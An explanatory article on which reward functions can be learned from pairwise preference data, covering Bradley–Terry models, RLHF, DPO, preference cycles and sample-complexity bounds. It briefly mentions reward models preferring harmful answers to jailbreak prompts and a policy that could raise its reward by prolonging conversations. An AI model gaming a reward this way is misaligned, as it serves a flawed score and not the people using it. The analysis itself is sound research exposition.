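# Which reward functions can be learned from preference data, and what makes them learnable

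## What does it mean to learn a reward function from comparisons?

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives a numerical score to an AI system's output. Developers fit it to records of which of two outputs a person, or sometimes another AI system, judged better. They then train the system to produce outputs that score well. Companies have used this method to make language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, more helpful and less harmful. The underlying statistical problem, estimating each contestant's strength from the results of many paired contests, is much older. Chess rating systems solve a version of it, and the usual model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952.

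A chess federation rates a fixed list of players, most of whom have played many games, but a reward model has to score texts that nobody has compared with anything. Whether the model can do this depends on what the true scores are like, how noisy the judgements are, and which pairs the judges saw.

### From judgements to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked paid labelers which of two short summaries of a Reddit post was better, meaning which conveyed the post more faithfully to somebody who would read only the summary. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. The post is called the prompt, written x, and each summary is a response, y. The program that writes summaries is a policy, π, which gives a probability π(y|x) to every possible response to a prompt. A reward function r gives a score r(x, y) to each pair of prompt and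 response.

Nobody observes the labelers' true reward function, if they have one. Developers have only preference data, which consists of triples of a prompt, the response that won (y⁺) and the response that lost (y⁻). They collect comparisons because people often find it far easier to state a preference than to assign calibrated scores (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

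Easier does not mean reliable. On a subset of the summary comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, a difference within the margin of error. So a theory of such data has to connect scores to the probability of winning a comparison, and the Bradley–Terry model does this with one formula:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

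Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If one summary has reward 2 and another has reward 1, the better one wins with probability σ(2 − 1), about 0.73, so roughly 27 labels in 100 will favour the worse summary. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so the data can determine a reward function at best up to a constant added to the rewards of all responses to the same prompt. Stiennon and colleagues handled this with a convention, shifting their scores so that the human-written summaries in the dataset averaged zero. The formula is an assumption about the judges. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this assumption is unreasonable when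 a dataset pools many raters, but they adopt it for most of their analysis.

To fit a reward function, developers look for the one under which the observed labels are most probable. That is maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimizing this loss:

L(r) = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the preference data

A pair adds about 0.31 to the sum behind that average if the fitted reward puts the winner ahead by 1, and about 1.31 if it puts the winner behind by 1. Minimizing the average amounts to logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to reward differences. Suppose the reward is linear, so that r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ lists measurable features of a summary, such as its length or the number of facts it keeps, and θ holds their weights. Fitting r is then exactly ordinary logistic regression with the feature differences φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x,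 y⁻) as inputs and no intercept. The same loss works when r is a neural network. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that they had already trained to write summaries and added a final layer that outputs a single number.

### Reward classes and PAC learning

The learner chooses a reward function from a set called the reward class, such as all linear functions of given features or all functions that a given network architecture can compute. The problem is realizable if the true reward is in this class and misspecified if it is not. For example, if the labelers care about accuracy but the features record only length, the problem remains misspecified no matter how many comparisons they make.

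The same distinction applies to policies. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider a class of reward models and a class of policies. Either class can contain its target when the other does not. They doubt that realizability usually holds in practice, citing OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, whose reward model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) while its policy had 175 billion.

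Learnability, unlike realizability, depends on data as well as on the class. The usual standard for it is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) adapts to comparisons. For a given kind of label noise and measure of error, a class is learnable if some algorithm, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, needs only a finite number n(ε, δ) of comparisons to return a function with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This number must be enough whichever function in the class is the true one and whatever distribution the pairs come from.

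The word "approximately" refers to ε, and "probably" refers to δ, which allows for an unrepresentative sample. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, there is at least a 99 percent chance of drawing a dataset that leads to a function with an error of at most 5 percent. Ge and colleagues call a class efficiently learnable if the required number of comparisons grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the dimension of the class, which for linear functions is the number of features. This guarantee is strong because it must hold for every distribution of pairs, including ones that no sensible developer would collect. A class may therefore fail to meet it because of a very artificial dataset.

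### Four goals

The definition works with any measure of error, and researchers have used several. Their theorems can look contradictory when they only use different measures. For example, three summaries of one post, A, B and C, might have true rewards 2, 1 and 0.

One goal is to predict the next label, which Pukdee and colleagues frame as estimating the probability that each response in a new pair wins. Even someone who knew the true rewards would mispredict some labels, since a labeler who compares A with B picks B 27 percent of the time. No amount of data can reduce the error rate on raw labels to 5 percent for such pairs. It makes more sense to measure the gap between the predicted probability and the true one, which the Bradley–Terry loss targets on average over the pairs in the data.

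Recovering the true order is a different goal. Ge and colleagues count an error when the learned function and the true function rank a randomly drawn pair differently. The learner trains on labels that contain mistakes but is scored against the true ranking. Suppose it assigns rewards of 6, 3 and 0 to the three summaries. The order is correct, but the predicted probability that A is preferred to B is 0.95, while the true probability is 0.73.

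That function also fails to recover the reward values, since its differences are three times too large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exact probabilities would give exact differences, because the difference in rewards equals the logarithm of the odds. Near certainty, though, small errors in probability become large errors in the reward difference. A winning probability of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of 4.6 and one of 0.999 to a difference of 6.9, so a prediction that is off by less than one percentage point can mean an error of 2.3 in the reward difference. For linear rewards, Ge and colleagues measure this kind of error as the distance between the learned weights and the true ones.

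Developers mostly want to end up with a good response. A learner that gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and 1 ranks B and C in the wrong order but still picks A. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) build their theory on this goal in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. In their setting, every response is either good, with reward 1, or bad, with reward 0. The learner receives several candidates from a reference policy, the model that developers start from, and has to pick a good one. If several are good, any of them will do. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the learner's chance of picking a bad candidate must be at most ε.

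Picking a good response can be easier than ranking responses correctly, but a nearly perfect ranking can still lead to a bad pick. Suppose a learned reward orders 100 summaries correctly, except that it puts the worst one on top. It misorders only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2 percent, yet anyone who picks its top-ranked summary gets the worst one. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, which compared policies trained only on a fixed dataset with policies trained on their own fresh responses. The policies trained on the fixed dataset were more accurate at telling the winner of a pair from the loser, but they wrote worse responses. Across the runs, the two abilities had little correlation. A preference model, not people, judged the responses, so the result concerns agreement with that model,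 but it still shows that accuracy on pairs is a poor measure of the quality of what a policy writes.

### RLHF and DPO

A learned reward can pick among finished candidates, as in the setting of Hanneke and colleagues. More often developers use it to change the policy itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually starts with a language model that developers have fine-tuned on good examples. This model serves as the reference policy, π_ref. They collect comparisons, fit a reward model r̂, and then adjust the policy π to maximize

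E[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalises the policy for drifting from the reference policy, and β sets the strength of that penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to responses that are rare under π_ref.

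Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for using the penalty despite that drawback. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the summaries close to those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are somewhat reliable. Labelers preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

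The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The solution multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. If π_ref can write only two summaries, with equal probability and rewards of 2 and 1, then the better one gets a probability of 0.73 with β = 1, 0.88 with β = 0.5, and more than 0.999 with β = 0.1. For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which is too large to compute. Developers therefore approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, typically using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts the policy towards those that scored well.

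Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They solved the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The troublesome Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing but that difference. What remains, β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], is the implicit reward of the policy. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, puts the implicit reward into the loss given earlier and trains the policy on it directly:

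L(π) = −average of log σ(β log [π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)])

If β = 1 and training has doubled the probability of the winning summary and halved that of the losing one, their implicit rewards are log 2 and −log 2. The difference is log 4, so the predicted probability that the winning summary is preferred is 4/5. Training gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF with PPO in tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

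DPO therefore also learns a reward function, but it searches a different class than RLHF does. DPO searches the implicit rewards of the policies that its network can represent, one for each policy, while RLHF searches the class that developers chose for the reward model. This difference matters if good reward functions are often simpler than the policies they reward, as Swamy and colleagues propose.

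### Offline, and two meanings of "online"

DPO in its original form is offline, meaning that it trains the policy only on responses in a fixed dataset. Researchers usually call RLHF online, but they use "online" for two procedures that differ in what the learner can find out.

| Setting | Responses used to train the policy | Where the judgements come from |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | A fixed dataset | The old labels |
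| Online with a fixed reward model | Fresh samples from the policy | A reward model fitted to the old labels |
| Online with new labels | Fresh samples from the policy | New judgements collected during training |

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses "online" for RLHF with a fixed reward model, where people label a dataset once and the reward model scores all later responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word for methods that collect new judgments during training, and cites companies that gather crowdworkers' preferences on updated models roughly every week. It calls PPO against a fixed reward model "offline PPO", though the same procedure counts as online in the first paper.

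Other papers define "online" differently. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), counts a method as online if it can query either the true judge or an approximation of it during training, which merges the last two rows of the table. Stiennon and colleagues called their own work offline because they sent comparisons to labelers in large batches, although those batches included summaries from the current policy. The loss does not determine whether a method is online, since DPO runs online when a person or model labels pairs that the current policy has just generated.

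Some procedures look like one kind but provide the information of another. Open-source groups usually can't afford fresh human feedback, so *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trains a preference model on existing datasets and uses it in place of human judges. The model gives new judgments throughout training, but they all derive from the existing data, so the method belongs in the middle row.

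Suppose every summary in the original dataset was short and the policy begins to write longer ones. If people label the longer summaries, their labels correct the reward model. If the reward model is fixed, its scores for long summaries are extrapolated from short ones, and drawing more samples from the policy provides no evidence of whether people like them. Swamy and colleagues use information theory to argue that sampling from the policy cannot create information about preferences, and that passing the data through a reward model can only lose information. An argument that online methods do better because they collect people's judgments of unfamiliar responses therefore applies only when there are new labels. If RLHF with a fixed reward model beats DPO on the same comparisons, it must be for another reason.

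## What can comparisons reveal about a reward, even with unlimited data?

More labels reduce sampling error, but they cannot distinguish between two reward functions that give every pair of responses the same winning probabilities. Both functions fit even an infinite dataset equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain indistinguishable under several kinds of data, and when this matters. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

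The constant that Stiennon and colleagues fixed by convention does not affect the optimal policy. Adding any function c(x) of the prompt to the reward of every response multiplies both the weight exp(r(x, y)/β) of each response and the normalizer Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β) in the exact solution of the RLHF objective. These factors cancel, so the policy does not change.

Preference data don't establish how scores compare across prompts. If a reward model gives 5 to a summary of one post and 2 to a summary of another, the data provide no evidence that the first summary is better. A developer who keeps only summaries that score above 3 is relying on a comparison that comes from the network's initialization and architecture, not from the labels.

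### Order and size

Labelers who always choose the response with the higher reward would give the same labels to summaries with rewards 2, 1 and 0 as to summaries with rewards 100, 1 and 0. Bradley–Terry labelers would prefer the first summary to the second 73 percent of the time when the rewards are 2 and 1, and almost always when they are 100 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited data, comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise reveal the size of reward differences, while noise-free comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards.

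An order is enough to pick the single best response, but RLHF also depends on how far apart the rewards are. With β = 1 and a reference policy that produces the three summaries equally often, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 lead to a policy that produces them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 give the same order, but the resulting policy produces the first summary almost every time.

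The sizes of rewards also matter when an action has uncertain results. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that has an equal chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risky action is better if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. In both cases, someone who compares outcomes without error ranks the prize above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so these labels can't determine which action to take.

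Inferring the size of reward differences from noisy labels requires knowing the form of the noise. If labelers are twice as consistent as the model assumes, the fitted differences will be twice as large as the true ones. A common scale factor preserves the order of the rewards, but labelers may also be more careful with some pairs than with others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a label as the true reward difference times an attention factor that varies between pairs, plus a default tendency such as a liking for familiar formats. Log-odds of 0.5 may then come from a difference of 0.5 that labelers noticed fully or from a difference of 5 that they mostly missed. An even split between two summaries can mean that they are equally good, or that one contains an error that is hard to spot. Xing proves that winning probabilities alone cannot separate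 reward, attention and default tendencies, so neither more labels of the same kind nor a larger reward model would help.

### When a Bradley–Terry reward exists

So far the labels have come from some reward function, however poorly they reveal it. Pukdee and colleagues make no such assumption and start from the records. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record drawn from the data has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. The conditional preference distribution gives the share of a pair's records in which y is the winner:

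ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)]

If labelers compared summaries A and B 1,000 times and chose A 730 times, ω is 0.73. It would also be 0.73 if they had chosen A in 73 of 100 comparisons. The distribution therefore describes what labelers prefer, independently of how often developers showed them each pair. It exists for any dataset, whatever process produced the labels.

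A Bradley–Terry reward reproduces these probabilities exactly if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every pair in the data,

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

The left side is the odds that y beats y′. Under this condition, each response has one strength, h, that is the same in every comparison, and the odds are the ratio of the two responses' strengths. The reward is then r = log h.

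Developers can guarantee this by drawing winners and losers independently. Suppose a good writer produces summaries A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a bad writer produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The developers always record the good writer's summary as the winner. A beats B with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and B beats A with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the odds are 3 to 1 in favor of A. Each summary's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the good writer divided by its probability under the bad writer, which gives about 1.1 for A, 0 for B and −1.6 for C. This formula resembles DPO's implicit reward, with the distribution of losers in place of the reference policy.

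Pukdee and colleagues also prove a weaker converse. If a Bradley–Terry reward r fits the data, some process with independent winners and losers has the same conditional preference distribution. They construct one by drawing losers from any distribution μ that covers all responses, and winners from μ multiplied by exp(r) and rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling changes the reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt, which cancels as before.

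They suggest checking in practice whether the winner and loser are independent, and warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for datasets in which somebody wrote the winner by editing the loser. But data can fail this check even when the model is right. Suppose developers sample two responses from one policy, and a labeler who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly picks the winner. The model is then correct, but the winner and loser are dependent, because a response that beat a strong opponent is probably strong itself.

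### Cycles, and what training finds instead

A simpler test uses loops of comparisons. If a reward fits, the odds of A against B, B against C and C against A are h(A)/h(B), h(B)/h(C) and h(C)/h(A). These multiply to 1, so the log-odds sum to zero. Xing shows that if the compared pairs link all the responses and no probability is 0 or 1, having the log-odds sum to zero around every loop is also enough for a reward to fit.

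Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each comparison has odds of 2 to 1, or log-odds of ln 2, so the three log-odds sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. No scalar reward can produce these preferences, since it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A.

Preferences can fail the test even when they contain no cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 2/3, the order is consistent. But odds of 2 to 1 in the first two comparisons require odds of 4 to 1 in the third, so A would have to beat C with probability 4/5. Whether a reward can represent these preferences therefore depends on the definition of "represent". *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent preferences unless they contain a Condorcet cycle, a loop in which the majority prefers each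 response to the next. That result requires the reward to predict only the majority's choice in each pair, whereas Pukdee and colleagues require it to predict the right probabilities.

Developers fit a Bradley–Terry reward whether or not one exists, and Pukdee and colleagues show what they get. The proof groups the records by pair. For a given pair, a fraction ω of the records favour y and the rest favour y′, so the average loss on that pair is

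−ω log p − (1 − ω) log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the fitted reward predicts for y. This cross-entropy equals the entropy of the labels, which no choice of reward can change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probability to the predicted one. Minimizing the loss therefore means minimizing the average divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The result is a KL projection: the Bradley–Terry model that comes closest to the true preferences on the pairs that labelers saw. If the reward class contains a function that fits exactly, training on unlimited data finds the right probabilities for those pairs. With limited data, the error depends also on the margins between rewards and the connectivity of the pairs.

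If labelers see the cycle's three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 0.5 for every comparison. The reward model would be the same if labelers had no preferences.

The best-fitting rewards also depend on how often labelers compare each pair. If they compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, with the same preferences as before, the best-fitting rewards become about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. The model now ranks C above B, although labelers choose B over C two times out of three.

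Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection on synthetic data with 16 items and a known reward between −1 and 1. They generated one dataset from a Bradley–Terry model. For the other, they added cycles by making A beat B, B beat C and C beat A slightly more often. Each item in a cycle gained as many wins as it lost, so the best-fitting reward stayed the same. The table gives the average absolute error in the pairwise probabilities and the root-mean-square error relative to that best-fitting reward, averaged over five runs.

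| Comparisons | Probability error, Bradley–Terry data | Probability error, cyclic data | Reward error, Bradley–Terry data | Reward error, cyclic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.242 | 0.253 |
| 8,192 | 0.043 | 0.081 | 0.152 | 0.150 |
| 131,072 | 0.028 | 0.066 | 0.098 | 0.073 |

Training approached the same reward in both cases, but with cycles the predicted probabilities stayed more than twice as far from the true ones. Part of that error would remain with any amount of data. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but the size of the cycles was set by hand, so the result can't be used to estimate how badly the model fits real preferences.

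Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Cycles accounted for 4.2 percent of the weighted variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 percent from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). A scalar reward does not fit these votes exactly, but it comes close. The best one lost about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or 0.0013 after a correction for noise, compared with about 0.08 for the cycle with probabilities of 2/3. But this analysis compares whole models by averaging over many prompts, which could hide larger cycles among the responses to a single prompt.

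AI judges also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested them on long answers to questions and found violation rates ranging from 4.7 percent for GPT-4o to 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5.

General preference models can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes them as scoring a pair of responses jointly, with the only requirement that swapping the two reverses the sign of the score. A bilinear version has learning guarantees when the learner can request new comparisons. However, with these models there may be no best response to train towards, because each one loses to some other.

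### Pooled raters

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when every labeler is consistent. Suppose one labeler ranks the summaries A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so pooling their labels gives the cycle with probabilities of 2/3. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* proves, for a standard model of random rankings, that with three or more labelers the probability of at least one such cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that inconsistent choices by language models can arise in the same way, when repeated samples mix several coherent orderings.

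In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treat the labeler's identity as one kind of hidden context, meaning anything that influences the labels but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that if labelers see all pairs equally often and the reward class is unrestricted, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to another response.

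The Borda count can contradict majority preferences even when they contain no cycle. In an example from Xing, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but labelers notice the difference between B and C much more readily than the other differences. At one setting, A beats B and C about 60 percent of the time each, and B beats C 88 percent of the time. A has a majority against both, with an average win rate of 60 percent. B averages 64 percent because it beats C so often, so the fitted reward ranks B first.

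Comparisons can also fail to show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20 percent gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 units, but four out of five labels favor leaving the information out, so the fitted reward does too. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover even the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many it receives. The usual method does recover this ranking if users' deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each response. The Pell Grant example breaks that condition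 because opinions differ far more about this information than about most other information.

Pairwise labels may not even reveal that labelers disagree. If half of them rank the summaries A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pairwise comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, or if everyone is indifferent and guesses. Asking each labeler to rank all three summaries would distinguish these cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports more generally that identifying the mix of labeler types requires rankings of at least three responses.

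Hidden context can affect safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which labelers judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52 percent of cases, the harmlessness model in 4 percent, and the mixed model in 25 percent. They also used the mixed data to train a model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response. Ranking responses by the low end of the range reduced the rate from the mixed model's 25 percent to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary mixed model. Wider ranges indicated where the two kinds of labels conflicted, but the researchers'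 choice to be cautious in those cases did not follow from the data.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Even one consistent labeler may be judging something other than the reward. The problem arises when people compare segments of behaviour, such as two short clips of an agent moving through a grid. Most methods assume that the preference depends on the return, the sum of the rewards within each segment. Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones. When actions have certain results, it is

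regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the segment + V*(end)]

where V* is the total reward that the best policy would collect from a given position onwards. Suppose each step costs 1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal, so that V*(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both have a return of −2. The first ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, while the second ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Most people would presumably prefer the first clip, as the regret model predicts. The researchers also collected preferences from online workers about clips of a delivery game, and regret predicted these better than return did.

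*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) concludes that if people do judge by regret, the usual fitting method, which assumes they judge by return, learns an approximation of the advantage function, which developers then use as a reward. The advantage of an action is the total reward from taking it and then acting optimally, minus the total from acting optimally throughout. It is zero for the best action and negative for all others. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed.

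The mistake does little damage if the fitted function matches the advantages exactly. The best action in every position has an advantage of zero, so an agent that maximizes the sum of advantages still behaves optimally. But the fitted function may be off by a constant, because adding the same amount to every step doesn't change preferences between segments of equal length. In a task that can end early, that constant can reverse the goal, since an agent that loses 1 per step will try to finish quickly, while one that gains 1 per step will avoid finishing.

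Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry comparisons of segments determine the reward of every possible step. This is consistent with the limit above because they allow segments of different lengths, and comparing a single step with an empty segment reveals the constant. So the comparisons developers ask for determine how much they can learn about the reward.

Return and regret give the same preferences for a chatbot that answers one question and stops. They can differ in a longer conversation, where a labeler may prefer a reply that asks a useful question because it will lead to a better answer later. The score of that reply then includes the value of the later turns. Developers usually train the policy to maximize the score of each reply separately, and Knox and colleagues point out that this is the right way to use an advantage function. Adding the scores over a whole conversation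 would be riskier because the labels leave a constant undetermined for every prompt. If those constants happened to be positive, the policy could raise its total just by keeping the conversation going.

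## When can a linear reward be learned?

The limits described so far hold even with unlimited data. When the number of comparisons is limited, what can be learned also depends on the reward class. The simplest to analyse is the linear class, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), with m known features φ and weights w. For a language model, the features usually come from an already trained network. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, remove the network's last layer, use the output of the remaining layers as features, and learn only the weights of a new last layer. In practice developers can also adjust the features while they fit the reward, but in the theory the features are fixed.

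### Comparisons as halfspaces

Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with true weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Summary A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for brevity, and summary B scores 0.5 and 0.8. The feature difference Δ = φ(A) − φ(B) is (0.4, −0.6), and the reward difference is w·Δ = 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10, so A is better.

A labeler who makes no mistakes picks A exactly when w·Δ is positive. The values of Δ that satisfy this form a halfspace, the set of points on one side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to w. Learning a linear reward from comparisons is therefore the same problem as learning a halfspace from labelled points, where each point is a feature difference. Learning theorists have studied this problem for decades.

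Each label also narrows the possible weights. Ge and colleagues assume that no weight is negative and that the weights sum to 1, so the accuracy weight a determines both. If A is better, then 0.4a must exceed 0.6(1 − a), so a is above 0.6. The weights consistent with all the labels so far form the version space.

When labelers make mistakes, they choose A with probability F(w·Δ), where F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2. The two common choices of F are the logistic function, which gives the Bradley–Terry model, and the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, which gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

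### Predicting the order

Without noise, Ge and colleagues show that a learner needs a number of comparisons of order

(m + log(1/δ))/ε

to get the order wrong in at most a fraction ε of new pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ. A reward function that misorders more than a fraction ε of pairs agrees with n correct labels with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, so bad candidates drop out quickly. There are infinitely many weight vectors, but they can order n pairs in only about (en/m)ᵐ different ways, which is why the requirement grows with the number of features.

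With 100 features, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 2,100 comparisons, up to an unspecified constant factor. Raising the confidence from 99 to 99.99 percent adds only about 90. With 4,096 features, the formula gives about 82,000, somewhat more than the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released. The guarantee holds for any distribution of pairs if the new pairs come from the same distribution. A reward that depends on only a few of the features can be learned from far fewer comparisons.

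Ge and colleagues take their formula from a classical result that contains an extra factor of log(1/ε), about 3 in this example. The formula is still correct, because Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* that support vector machines achieve the formula's bound for halfspaces. Support vector machines choose the separating plane with the widest gap to the nearest points.

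### Near-ties

Ge and colleagues prove that when labels are noisy and F is continuous at zero, as it is in both common models, linear rewards are no longer efficiently learnable for this goal. An opponent can show the learner the same two summaries every time, one slightly more accurate and the other slightly briefer. Their order depends on the weights, but their rewards are almost equal, so the labels are close to coin flips. Because every pair is the same, the learner gets either all of them right or all of them wrong.

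If the rewards of two summaries differ by 0.01, the better summary wins 50.25 percent of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, and a majority vote needs about 108,000 labels to identify it with 95 percent confidence. If the rewards differ by 0.001, it needs about 11 million. In general, when the better summary wins with probability 1/2 + t, the learner needs on the order of log(1/δ)/t² labels to identify it with probability at least 1 − δ.

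The published proof sets t = exp(−1/ε) and uses 1/t as the number of labels needed, where it should use 1/t², so the number it derives grows exponentially in 1/ε. This understates the problem, because t need not depend on ε. For any number of comparisons n, the opponent can choose a pair with t far below 1/√n, and the learner will do little better than guess. No finite number of comparisons is enough, so the class isn't learnable for this error measure.

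This is less serious than it sounds, because the error measure counts picking the worse of two summaries whose rewards differ by 0.001 as heavily as confusing an excellent summary with a terrible one. The first mistake loses only 0.001 of reward.

Predicting the next label, mistakes included, stays easy for a similar reason. In the pair that differs by 0.001, the true order mispredicts 49.975 percent of labels and the reversed order mispredicts 50.025 percent, so getting the order wrong costs 0.05 percentage points. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settle the general case. Let L* be the error rate of the best function in the class. For linear rewards, their learner's error rate exceeds L* by at most the order of

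√(L*(m + log(1/δ))/n) + (m + log(1/δ))/n

This holds for every distribution of pairs and every kind of noise. So (m + log(1/δ))/ε² labels are enough, up to a constant, to come within ε of the best function. Ignoring the constant, that is about 42,000 labels in the example with 100 features. The constant in the theorem is 200 million, so the result shows how the number of labels needed grows but can't be used to set a labelling budget. The learner's predictions also may not match any linear reward. Choosing the linear reward that makes the fewest mistakes on the training labels gives the same rate when L* is not close to zero, but finding it can take an impractical amount of computation.

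Learning the true order becomes possible again if near-ties are rare. The usual formal version is the Tsybakov noise condition, which limits the share of pairs whose label probability is within t of 1/2 to A·t^(α/(1−α)), for some constants A and α. Ge and colleagues also assume that the pairs are well spread out, and conclude that a polynomial number of comparisons is enough, with an exponent that grows like 1/α.

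Their proof that the common noise models meet the condition has errors. For instance, its bound on the probability of a near-tie exceeds 1 for the closest ties. A direct argument fixes this step. If the feature differences have a bounded density and thin tails, the probability that a pair lies within a distance h of the dividing plane shrinks almost in proportion to h. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the label probability for a pair at distance h differs from 1/2 by about h/4, so near-random labels are rare too.

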